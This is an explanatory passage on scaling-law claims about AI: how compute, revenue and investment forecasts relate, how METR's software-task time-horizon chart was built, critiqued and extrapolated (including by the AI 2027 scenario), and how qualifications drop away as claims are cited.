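A gigawatt here measures the power of all the computers OpenAI can use, including those that answer customers' questions, whereas the scaling papers counted the operations in one training run. Any two quantities that triple each year will fit this closely, and three points can't show which one drives the other. More compute may have brought in more customers, as Friar firmly believed, but it is just as plausible that growing demand persuaded investors to pay for more compute.

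These figures, the only published ones that connect OpenAI's compute to money, also don't support Altman's claim of super-exponential value. Revenue rose tenfold while compute rose 9.5-fold, so c in the formula above was about 1, and revenue grew roughly in proportion to resources. This doesn't refute Altman, because customers may gain more value than they pay for.

Friar warned in the same article that growth "does not move in a perfectly smooth line" and that capacity sometimes leads usage and sometimes lags it. On 30 April, answering concerns that OpenAI had missed internal targets, she called it a young business "not perfectly forecastable across every single metric", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CFO Sees ‘Vertical Wall of Demand’ for Products* (2026). By August her emphasis had shifted, and she wrote in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* (2026) that progress compounds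 fastest when the entire system improves together, crediting software, chips designed for OpenAI's own workloads, and products.

### The claim in investment

AWS Labs, which publishes code and guides for Amazon's cloud business, says the trends in loss from the 2020 paper "justified sustained investment in large-scale accelerator capacity". MacKenzie collected two banks' investment forecasts. Morgan Stanley's researchers expected $2.9 trillion of spending on data centres worldwide from 2025 to 2028, or about $725 billion a year. Citigroup expected $7.8 trillion of AI investment from 2025 to 2030, or $1.3 trillion a year, more than the US defence budget.

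Investors value the companies that make the models very highly. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, raised $65 billion in May 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI was valued at $852 billion when it also filed confidentially for a share sale, CBS News reported.

A company that sells shares to the public in the United States has to list the risks in its prospectus. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, refers buyers to the risk factors. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reported that these include a warning that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought the company had still played down the danger.

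In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Mowshowitz put Anthropic's commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion and described its core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI. According to his summary, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Its investors are therefore betting on both larger training runs and a feedback process that none of the scaling papers measured.

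Anthropic's third quarter also fits poorly with the idea that revenue simply follows compute. Mowshowitz reported revenue of $16.8 billion, up about 45 percent in three months, a sharp slowdown in growth. He blamed the slowdown mostly on a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with its rivals'. If he is right, sales depended on how good customers found the models as well as on how much computing Anthropic could buy.

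A logarithmic curve would suggest that an AI bubble will deflate slowly, with each new model a little more disappointing than the last, but MacKenzie thought financial markets rarely behave that way. Fear of missing out keeps a bubble growing until something, perhaps a small event, bursts it.

AI shares fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. The fall is not evidence that the scaling laws had failed, since models' loss can keep falling as the laws predict while companies earn too little to pay for the training.

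### The dissenters and the record of 2025 and 2026

*larger language models may disappoint you*, an early reply to Branwen written when GPT-3 was the leading model, accepted that loss would keep falling with more compute and data. It expected larger models to produce text that sounded like abstract reasoning, but expected little to come of it. This forecast about language models failed badly, since by 2026 they were proving research-level theorems. It is harder to judge as a forecast about scale alone, because developers had also trained those models with reinforcement learning.

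The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disputed the same step in *AI scaling myths* (2024). They argued that scaling laws predict only how well a model guesses the next word, that no law predicts which abilities will follow, and that developers were running short of good text. They saw almost no chance that scaling alone would produce AGI. Supporters of scaling could reply that new abilities had kept appearing as prediction error fell, even if nobody had predicted which ones. Narayanan and Kapoor were right about what the laws measure, but readers who concluded that progress was about to stall were wrong, because developers did not rely on scaling pretraining alone.

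Ilya Sutskever was a more surprising critic because, as a co-founder of OpenAI, he had helped to make the case for scale. Branwen quoted him saying that success had required data, compute and "conviction". In a talk in December 2024, Sutskever called data "the fossil fuel of AI" and said that compute was growing but data was not, "because we have but one internet". But a specialist told MacKenzie that AI systems might soon create reliable new data themselves. The language researcher Lonneke van der Plas gave MacKenzie a reason to doubt this. A model trained on all the Maltese text online, much of which is bad machine translation, turns out much worse than one trained on carefully selected text.

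Both had a point. In reinforcement learning, a model produces its own training material by attempting tasks. This works best where a program can check the result, such as a proof or code, but no program can reliably tell good Maltese from bad. Sutskever's limit therefore applied to the method he was describing, and developers got past it first in fields where results are easy to check.

Sara Hooker, who had criticised compute thresholds in 2024, widened her argument in *On the slow death of scaling* (2025). She again pointed to small models that beat much larger ones, and added that relying on scale leads researchers to neglect other ways to make progress. The performance of small models supports her argument, but "slow death" is a less accurate description of scaling, because the compute used to train the largest language models is still growing about fivefold a year.

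The advocates have a mixed record too. Branwen thought GPT-3 was unlikely to start an arms race, but it did. He also asked whether researchers would soon be discussing networks 100 times larger, trained on 100 times the data and combined with agents that learn thousands of tasks, such as coding. In October 2025 he added the answer "Roughly, yes". Altman asked readers in 2025 to imagine a software agent that could, with a lot of supervision, do most of what an engineer with a few years' experience can do on tasks of up to a couple of days. He was close, since by late 2026 the best agents often finished software tasks of a day or more.

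Those successes don't show how much of the progress came from scale. When Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, the investor Tomasz Tunguz (2025) took its performance as proof that the scaling laws for pretraining were intact. He also wrote that the model had one trillion parameters, the same as its predecessor, though Google does not publish that number. If it is right, the gain came from something other than added parameters, perhaps from more training data, which would fit the scaling laws, or from better methods, which would not test them.

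The two causes are also hard to separate because many new methods, such as reinforcement learning and long reasoning, need more compute. Epoch AI's index began to rise faster in mid-2024, when reasoning models arrived. Lewis pointed out that many new mathematics and coding benchmarks appeared at about the same time. These separate strong models from weak ones more sharply than older tests do, so part of the acceleration may come from the tests. He called his evidence far from conclusive.

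Altman's figures allow a rough estimate of how much AI progress comes from new methods and how much from scale. If the cost of a given level of AI falls tenfold a year, and a dollar spent on AI chips buys 49 percent more computing each year, as Epoch AI reports, then cheaper computing explains a factor of 1.5 and other improvements explain a factor of about 6.7. Training compute for the largest language models grows about fivefold a year. On Altman's logarithmic scale, 6.7-fold and fivefold are steps of nearly the same size, so new methods would account for slightly more of the progress than scale. The estimate could easily be off by a wide margin, because prices also fall when companies accept lower profits, and a method that makes answers cheaper does not necessarily make the best model better.

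## METR's time horizons: a software benchmark read as a forecast of general AI

Altman claimed that a model's intelligence grows with the logarithm of its resources, but he gave no unit for intelligence. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, uses a unit that is easy to understand, the time a person needs to do the same work. Its best-known chart plots the length of the software tasks that AI models can complete against each model's release date. That length has doubled every few months.

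METR published the chart in March 2025. The announcement, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, states that it was "unclear how this corresponds to real-world impact" and that AI models could not reliably do even fairly low-skill computer work, such as that of a remote executive assistant. Many people who later cited the chart left out these caveats.

### Timing people, then testing models

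Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled about 170 tasks for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. The 66 shortest are single steps in a developer's work, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four files, which takes three seconds. Another 97 take between a minute and 30 hours. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes, and writing a script that converts data between formats takes 56 minutes. The remaining few are eight-hour machine-learning research problems.

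METR timed its own staff on the shortest tasks. For the longer ones, it hired professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and paid bonuses for finishing and for finishing quickly. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts only. About half of the 558 attempts at the longer tasks succeeded. Researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no usable human time.

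Each model then tried each task about eight times, with the same tools as the people, and a program marked every attempt as a success or a failure. To summarise the results, Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve, which falls from near 1 to near 0 as tasks get longer:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is how long the task takes a human, and β sets how steeply the curve falls. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the model's 50 percent time horizon.

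Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original paper, had a horizon of 59 minutes and reached 80 percent success on tasks of about 15 minutes. These two points make β almost exactly 1, so the model's odds of success are h divided by t. Its odds on a two-hour task are about one to two, a 33 percent chance of success, and its chance on an eight-hour task is about 11 percent. Success therefore declines gradually as tasks get longer, and the horizon is the length at which it reaches 50 percent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes finished tasks that take a person far longer than an hour and sometimes failed at tasks that take a person ten minutes.

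Finally, METR plotted the horizons of 11 leading models on a logarithmic axis against their release dates. The models ranged from GPT-2 in 2019, with a horizon of about two seconds, to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025. Along the best-fitting straight line, the horizon doubled every 212 days, or about seven months, with a 95 percent interval of 171 to 249 days.

Kwa and colleagues trusted this slope more than any single model's horizon. If their tasks were too easy for AI, every model's horizon would be too long by a similar factor, which would raise the whole line without changing its slope. But the slope depended on which models they included. The horizon doubled about every six months when they used only models from 2023 and 2024, and about every three months when they used only models from 2024. They considered these samples too small to extrapolate from and added the very short tasks to measure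 older models.

### The extrapolation to a month of work

The paper's forecast is for a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, which Kwa and colleagues chose partly because new employees start to be useful after about that long.

They worked through an example with OpenAI's o1, which has a horizon of 39 minutes. A one-month horizon is eight doublings away, which would take 4.8 years from o1's release at 218 days per doubling. If the true doubling time were twice as long, the date would be 4.8 years later. If o1's true horizon were half the measured one, the date would be only one doubling, or 0.6 years, later. For a forecaster using the chart, getting the slope right therefore matters much more than getting any one model's horizon right.

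After varying their data and methods thousands of times, Kwa and colleagues got an 80 percent interval from late 2028 to early 2031. They wrote that it left out future changes in the trend and doubts about whether the tasks resemble real work, "which are responsible for the majority of our uncertainty". The forecast in the abstract is also conditional on the results being able to "generalize to real-world software tasks".

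METR also gave reasons the trend might change. Reinforcement learning had recently made models better at long chains of actions, which could keep speeding up progress or be a one-time gain. Limits on computing power might slow the growth. Once horizons reached tens of hours, AI systems would probably take over a substantial part of AI research and speed it up.

### One point on the chart: Claude Opus 4.5

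On 19 December 2025 METR added Claude Opus 4.5, with a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and a 95 percent interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR calculates such intervals by bootstrapping, which means randomly resampling the existing tasks and attempts thousands of times and recomputing the horizon each time. In 2.5 percent of the samples, the horizon was below 1 hour 49 minutes.

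The top of the interval is about 11 times the bottom, which is 3.5 doublings, or two years of progress at the seven-month rate. The upper end was especially uncertain because only 14 of the tasks took people eight hours or more. Thomas Kwa, the paper's first author, wrote in *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, a January 2026 note for METR, that he had no idea whether the model's "true" horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5. He also saw little point in caring whether a model was 10 or 20 percent above the previous best.

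### What a horizon does not measure

A time horizon measures the difficulty of a task by how long a person would need to do it. Kwa began his note with the most common misreading, that it is how long an AI can work on its own. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page that carries the chart, that models are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. A model with a five-hour horizon might spend one hour on a task that takes a person five.

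METR found that time horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but horizons for computer work that requires looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. At that ratio, a five-hour horizon in software corresponds to three to eight minutes. Kwa estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

In some fields, task length hardly predicts success. OpenAI tested models on freelance programming jobs and found no correlation between a model's success rate and a job's price, which should roughly reflect the hours the job takes. Kwa did not know why the two were uncorrelated.

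The time assigned to a task also depends on who is timed. On five issues from METR's own code, hired professionals took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained that code. An hour-long task on METR's scale may therefore take an experienced employee only a few minutes. METR suggests reading an eight-hour horizon in terms of what a new hire or freelancer could do in eight hours.

Real work is also messier than a test. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as unclear goals or the need to coordinate with others in real time. The average task had 3.2 of them and none had more than eight, while writing a good research paper would involve at least nine. Each additional kind lowered the models' success rate by about 8 percentage points. Models improved at the same rate on the messier tasks as on the cleaner ones, which supports the trend, but the comparison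 doesn't cover work as messy as writing a research paper.

METR put GPT-5's time horizon at 50 percent success at 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A model with this success rate is useful if someone can easily check its work. Where mistakes are serious and hard to spot, Kwa wrote, a task may need 98 percent success before it is worth handing over. Horizons at 80 percent success were four to six times shorter than those at 50 percent.

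METR cannot yet measure a 99 percent horizon. Kwa estimated that doing so would take about 300 very different tasks at each length, with almost no errors. If 2 percent of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98 percent, and every model's 99 percent horizon would come out as zero.

### The chart in the news and in campaigns

*Against the METR graph*, published in the online magazine Transformer in January 2026, described how researchers, engineers and businesspeople repeatedly posted screenshots of the chart, often implying that AI would soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. The article included Transformer among the publications that regularly cited the chart. Zhengdong Wang, an engineer at Google DeepMind, had called it "many people's first introduction to the case that AI will be a big deal".

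On 25 February 2026 the British radio station Coast FM published *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure*, which reported that, according to METR, AI "is getting twice as good" roughly every seven months. METR had measured the length of software tasks that AI could complete, and there is no unit for how good AI is overall. The seven-month figure was also out of date, because a month earlier METR had published a much shorter doubling time for recent models.

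In April the New York Times compared the chart to Moore's law, according to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Two months earlier, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt had compared it to the Keeling Curve, which records the rise of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, because he thought the chart could do for the risks of AI what that curve had done for the climate. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, objected that Moore's law and the Keeling Curve track physical quantities that people can measure directly, whereas a time horizon is a statistical estimate. They also credited the chart with helping to start the campaign to slow AI development, whose supporters include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Senator Bernie Sanders.

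Campaigners' forecasts don't depend much on the chart's precision. If horizons double every seven months, a tenfold error in every horizon shifts the predicted dates by less than two years, as Kwa and colleagues also noted. The forecasts depend more on the assumption that the trend in software tasks applies to AI in general, which the paper has no measurements to support.

Some publications that use METR's trend also keep its caveats. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of how coding agents affect the software business, extends the trend to estimate when horizons will reach a working week, month and year. It states that a horizon is not the time an agent can work unattended, leaves out models with horizons above 16 hours, where METR considers its measurements unreliable, and calls the dates "an extrapolation if the fitted trend continues".

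### What AI 2027 added

The best-known forecast built on METR's data is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025. They run the AI Futures Project and have called METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". In their scenario, AI can do tasks by 2027 that would take people years. This is well before the dates in METR's paper.

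The earlier date comes from an added assumption that each doubling takes less time than the one before. Growth is then faster than exponential and curves upward even on a logarithmic chart, like Kurzweil's curve for computing. The table uses invented numbers to illustrate how much a small change in this assumption matters, starting from a horizon of five hours and a first doubling of four months.

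| Each doubling takes | Doublings in three years | Horizon after three years |
|---|---|---|
| As long as the one before | 9 | 1.3 working years |
| 5 percent less time | 11.7 | 8 working years |
| 10 percent less time | 21.9 | more than 9,000 working years |

In the last row the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. Kwa and colleagues pointed out that an AI able to do everything a human expert can do would have an infinite horizon, since no task would be too long for it. If anyone ever builds such a system, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially.

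The disagreement is about timing, and the data do little to settle it. METR fitted a plain exponential and a curve that goes to infinity at a fixed date to the models released up to March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better. Kwa wrote that changing this one assumption in the AI Futures Project's later forecasting model can move the predicted date of the first fully automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

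Early measurements fell short of the *AI 2027* scenario. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a time horizon of 25 minutes at 80 percent success. A commenter in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a LessWrong thread, noted that the scenario's accelerating line reached four hours by the end of that year. No model came close at 80 percent success, because Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of less than five hours even at 50 percent, and 80 percent horizons are several times shorter.

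Another forum member, ryan_greenblatt (2025), had expected faster progress than METR's trend. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, he wrote that before GPT-5 he had found the case for a horizon of about eight hours by August 2025 reasonably compelling. The horizon had instead doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with about 210 days historically. He concluded that progress was probably somewhat faster than before, but without the large jump that case implied.

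In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the blogger Mowshowitz described AI progress that November as several months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027*. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) His evidence was a METR report on Anthropic, which found that AI was roughly doubling the pace of progress there. This speedup is a different quantity from the time horizon, so the scenario can overestimate one while underestimating the other.

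### New tasks and shorter doubling times

METR revised its measurements in January 2026. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, for a total of 228. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest.

Adding more long tasks narrowed the uncertainty intervals for strong models. Claude Opus 4.5's estimated time horizon moved to 5 hours 20 minutes, with an interval from 2 hours 50 minutes to about 12 hours. The estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent, while those for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent. The trend line became steeper because estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones.

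| Measurement | Models | Doubling time | Growth in one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original paper | 2019–2025 | 212 days | 3.3-fold |
| Time Horizon 1.1, with older figures for the first models | 2019–2025 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Original tasks | since 2023 | 165 days | 4.6-fold |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

The third and fourth rows cover the same period and mostly the same models, but estimated growth rises from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold a year, largely because the tasks differ. METR thought the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty, and acknowledged that it had no rigid rule for selecting them. The choice of tasks made no difference over the whole period from 2019, because METR could not run the oldest models on the new set.

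A horizon is easiest to estimate when a model succeeds at some tasks and fails at others of similar length, but by then the strongest models were succeeding at nearly every task. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) noted that most tasks in the original calculation had taken people eight hours or less, so METR needed longer ones.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in mid-January that the best time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026. Seven weeks later, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 already had a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra did not take the 12 hours literally, because the task set was nearly exhausted, but still considered the forecast much too conservative.

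On 8 May METR added the last model to its old chart, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with METR's current tasks. A few weeks earlier, a journalist had written in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) that the most famous chart in AI might soon be obsolete.

METR's replacement appeared on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) used tasks that would take people far longer, as well as more open-ended ones. Citing a report by The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons were doubling roughly every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year.

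Results were much weaker on work that requires judgement. METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its researchers considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These findings come from Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review. The magazine observed that people had often misread the original chart because its measures are complex.

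Newsroom America stated that the original chart showed time horizons doubling every four months, but the original paper put the figure at seven months. Faisal made the same mistake. Both probably attributed the faster rate of recent years to the first publication, which hides the most interesting thing about the record, that the growth sped up.

Sayash Kapoor, who in 2024 had criticised predictions based on scaling, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models did worse on open-ended tasks. A likely reason is that reinforcement learning suits work that a program can check, which includes all of METR's original tasks. Kwa noted that any task a program can grade can also be used for training, so a benchmark of such tasks will tend to overestimate performance on real work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* likewise found the recent speed-up concentrated in programming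 and mathematics, and cautioned that progress may not have sped up on tasks that are harder to verify.

### Faster than the authors' own extrapolation

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 59 minutes when the paper came out. With the horizon doubling every 212 days, the best model 20 months later would have had a horizon of about seven hours. The reported working week is more than five times as long.

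The comparison is rough because METR measured the week-long horizon on new tasks, but growth also accelerated on the old ones. In his January note, Kwa wrote that horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since the paper, or one doubling every three and a half months. He also stood by what he considered the paper's most important results, a long-run doubling time of six to seven months and a one-month horizon in 2030.

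A 40-hour horizon is about two doublings short of a month of work, or 167 hours. If each doubling takes 3.6 months, models would reach a month around the middle of 2027, more than a year before the start of METR's original interval. Kwa and colleagues had also extended the trend of 2024 and 2025 alone, which gave a 50% chance of reaching a month in 2027 or early 2028, but they had much less confidence in that line, which was fitted to six models.

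Most people who repeated METR's trend without its qualifications overstated what AI could do. METR's main forecast, however, underestimated the speed of the trend itself. *AI 2027* correctly predicted that growth would accelerate but got the timing wrong, at least for 2025.

### Statistical criticisms

Nguyen and Fithian used METR's public data on 228 tasks and 26 models to question METR's assumption that every doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. They replaced METR's formula with a spline, a flexible curve that can be flat in one range and steep in another. They estimated each task's difficulty from which models solved it, using item-response theory, the method behind Epoch AI's capabilities index.

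They found that difficulty for AI is nearly flat across tasks of 2 to 30 minutes. Tasks of 25 minutes were hardly more difficult than tasks of 3 minutes, so a model could raise its horizon from 3 minutes to 30 by improving only a little. Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours was much harder, though it is the same tenfold step on METR's chart. The flat range most affected models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, which came mostly from the GPT-4 era.

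They tested whether their curve was better by fitting it to part of the data and predicting the rest. It was more accurate than the METR method they used as a baseline on all 12 of their measures, although for most individual models the difference was too small to be sure of. They did not dispute the exponential growth, which their method also shows.

Their results also partly support METR's chart. Besides a horizon, their method gives each model an ability score based on its success at every task. When put on the same scale, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost exactly, and more closely than the method's own corrected horizons did. METR's line may therefore measure ability at software tasks well, even where its label in minutes and hours is misleading.

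The link between difficulty and human time matters most for the future of the chart, because difficulty may not keep rising steadily for tasks that take weeks or months. If it levels off again over some range of task lengths, horizons could shoot up while ability barely changes, and if it rises steeply, the chart would appear to stall. METR's formula could not detect either change. Nguyen and Fithian's test also has limits, because it assumes that the tasks represent real software work and that METR timed them well.

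*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on LessWrong on 29 November, examines the second assumption. METR treats the human time for each task as exact, although it often comes from a few successful attempts or an estimate. Allowing for this uncertainty widened the intervals by 14 percent. Counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent, since a person who gives up after three hours has shown that the task can take longer. If METR's testers as a group were faster or slower than typical professionals by as much as individuals differ from one another, all horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3.

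The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, because an error common to all tasks shifts the trend line without changing its slope. Kwa and colleagues gave the same reason for trusting their slope. A factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months at the latest rate.

An error that grows with task length would change the slope of the trend line. ErnestScribbler suggested that METR may have given the hardest tasks to its strongest testers, which the public data cannot rule out. Strong testers finish sooner, so the long tasks would look shorter than they are, and the newest models' horizons would be too low. Tom Cunningham of METR raised a related concern, which Kwa included in his note. Most of the longest tasks have only estimated times, so a consistent mistake in the estimates would distort the apparent acceleration of 2025. Both concerns are strongest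 for recent models, whose horizons are the ones people quote.

### The comparison with work inside companies

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam directly criticized the chart's use as a forecast of real work. He compared the benchmark horizons at 80 percent success with figures OpenAI and Google had published on how their own staff use AI.

| Compared with the companies' own figures | OpenAI | Google |
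|---|---|---|
| Benchmark horizon of the same models | 33 times longer | 41 times longer |
| Horizon in the original *AI 2027* scenario | 111 times longer | 114 times longer |
| Benchmark horizon of the best models on 1 September 2026 (26.7 hours) | 133 times longer | 177 times longer |

Dividing the 26.7 hours by the ratios in the last row gives about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 for Google. Naam thought benchmark designers favour clear-cut tasks because a program has to judge the result, and credited METR with understanding the problem and working on it.

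METR had stopped adding models in May, so Naam estimated the benchmark horizons in his comparison from Epoch AI's capabilities index. The 26.7-hour figure therefore depends on converting index scores to time horizons, in a range where METR considered its own data unreliable.

Naam's readers raised this objection, and he answered it in an addendum along with two others. The second was that Anthropic might be far ahead, which would affect only the last row of the table, because the first row compares the same models with themselves. Naam had little Anthropic data to compare because the company had not published figures as detailed as OpenAI's, and he criticised it for that and for making METR redact its most compelling evidence. The third was that if some of the work staff hand to AI is impossible, no model could reach a high success rate on it, and the measured horizon would be too short.

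METR's own findings explain much of the gap if the companies count the time their own staff would need. Those staff know the code, and METR found that such people work 5 to 18 times faster than the professionals it hired. Dividing OpenAI's 33-fold gap by that factor leaves a factor of about two to seven for messy work and everything else. Naam's criticism still applies, because an executive who expects AI to take over a day of an experienced employee's work needs the company's figure, not METR's.

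Naam's claim about speed would be more damaging if it holds up. He found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than either *AI 2027* or the benchmark trend implied, so the gap was widening. A constant gap only delays the forecast dates, and even a 33-fold gap delays them by only about a year and a half at 3.6 months per doubling. A widening gap would mean that the horizon on real work doubles more slowly than the chart shows, and every extrapolation depends on the doubling time. However, the four months Naam examined cover only about one doubling at METR's latest rate.

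## How qualifications are lost between a paper and its readers

Most people who repeated the claims about chips, internet traffic and AI probably did not mean to mislead. Sociologists and medical researchers have studied how claims lose their qualifications, mostly in biology and medicine, where they could compare later statements with the original papers. Few of them studied forecasts, so their findings apply only partly to trend claims.

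### How a claim becomes a fact

Bruno Latour and Steve Woolgar studied a laboratory that isolated hormones from the brain. In *An Anthropologist Visits the Laboratory*, a chapter of their book *Laboratory Life* (1979), they described its work as an effort to persuade other scientists to drop the qualifiers, or "modalities", from a statement. For example, dropping the modality from "The structure of GH.RH was reported to be X" leaves "The structure of GH.RH is X".

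Latour and Woolgar sorted statements into five types. The table applies their types to an invented sentence about training compute.

| Type | Description | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Conjecture | Training compute may be doubling every six months. |
| 2 | Claim with a remark about the evidence | The few published figures suggest that training compute has been doubling about every six months. |
| 3 | Statement with its source | Researchers have estimated that training compute doubles every six months. |
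| 4 | Plain assertion | Training compute doubles every six months. |
| 5 | Assumption that nobody states | Three years from now, the largest training run will need 64 times as much compute. |

The last sentence relies on an unstated doubling time, since six doublings give a factor of 64. It is also a forecast, although nobody along the way argued that the rate would last.

In the laboratory, scientists often had good reasons to drop a qualifier. They trusted a peak on a chart more if it appeared again under independent conditions, and a claim more if other laboratories agreed. One of the laboratory's papers showed that a synthetic hormone lowered growth hormone in rats as well as the natural version did. Of the 53 papers that cited it between 1974 and 1977, 31 used the result as a fact, four confirmed it with new data and one raised doubts. Nobody can confirm a forecast this way before its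 date arrives. New measurements can support a claim about past growth, but predicting that the growth will continue needs a separate argument.

Latour and Woolgar warned that wording alone does not show how firmly people believe a statement. Naming a source can weaken a claim by reminding readers that somebody made it, or strengthen one that would otherwise have no support. The Commerce Department cited UUNET for the 100-day doubling of Internet traffic on one page and stated it as fact on another. Some readers may have found the version that named UUNET more convincing, since UUNET ran a large part of the network.

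### Claims that spread without data

A claim can also come to be treated as fact without any new evidence. *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (Greenberg, 2009) examined the belief that beta amyloid, a protein known from Alzheimer's disease, also injures muscle in people with the disease inclusion body myositis. It mapped the 675 citations given for this belief by the 242 PubMed papers that discussed it.

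Ten of the papers contained the most relevant patient data. Four of these, all from one laboratory, supported the belief and received 94 percent of the 214 citations to the ten. The other six weakened or contradicted it and received 6 percent. Two of those six came from the same laboratory as the supportive four, so citing authors seem to have favoured a result rather than a research group.

A citation path is a chain of references from one paper to another. Between 1996 and 2007, the number of supportive citations grew sevenfold, to 636, while the number of citation paths grew 777-fold, to about 220,000. If 1,000 paths start from a review article, a new paper that cites the review adds 1,001 paths without adding any data. Four reviews by one research group lay on 95 percent of the paths.

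Greenberg called the change from hypothesis to fact through citation alone "citation transmutation". One paper proposed that deposits of amyloid "may represent early changes" in the disease. A later paper cited it for the plain statement that the deposits come before other damage to the muscle. Of the 37 citations across the network for claims about this timing, nine were to papers that did not discuss it.

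He did not test whether the belief was true. He chose it because it mattered to patients, so his study cannot show how common such networks are. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes a second case, an operation to remove bowel cancer that has spread to the lungs. It maps the citations in 51 follow-up studies of the operation and reports a "frenzy of mutual citation". An article that questioned whether the operation worked received only two citations.

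In *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support*, Puy, Linga and colleagues (2025) applied Greenberg's method to two widely repeated claims, that irrigation produces 40 percent of the world's crops and that it takes 70 percent of the fresh water people withdraw. They collected 3,693 documents from 1966 to 2024 and found that only about 1.5 percent of those cited for these numbers contained data to support them. From the available data, they calculated that irrigation produces 18 to 50 percent of crops, based on wheat and maize, and takes 45 to 90 percent of the water.

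The oldest source with data behind the 40 percent figure is a forecast by L'vovich that irrigation would need to supply 40 percent of the world's grain in 2000. The later claim was about all crops in the present. But only one document in the network cites L'vovich, so the popular figure may have come from somewhere else. The 70 percent figure has reached the fifth of Latour and Woolgar's stages, because the land model CLM4.5 uses it as an input, and anyone who runs the model relies on it whether or not they know it is there.

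Puy and colleagues also counted how often authors changed the strength of a claim when they cited it. In 9 percent of citation paths an uncertain claim became a firm one, for example when "approximately 70%" became "70%". In about 8 percent a firm claim became uncertain, so authors in this network added qualifications almost as often as they removed them. Far more of the paths, 60 to 80 percent, led to documents without supporting data. But the irrigation figures had few remaining qualifications, whereas a new trend claim usually comes with a time span and a margin of error.

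### Press releases and summaries

Readers outside a field rarely see the paper itself. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases from 20 leading British universities with the papers they described and with 668 news stories. The researchers looked for advice more direct than the paper's, stronger claims about cause and effect, and conclusions about people drawn from studies of animals, cells or simulations. They rated causal claims on a scale with steps much like Latour and Woolgar's. A claim that drinking wine "is associated with" cancer is near the bottom of the scale, a claim that it "might increase" the risk is higher, and a claim that it "increases" the risk is at the top.

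| Kind of exaggeration | Share of press releases | Share of news stories after an exaggerated release | Share of news stories after an accurate release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Cause and effect | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Conclusions about people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

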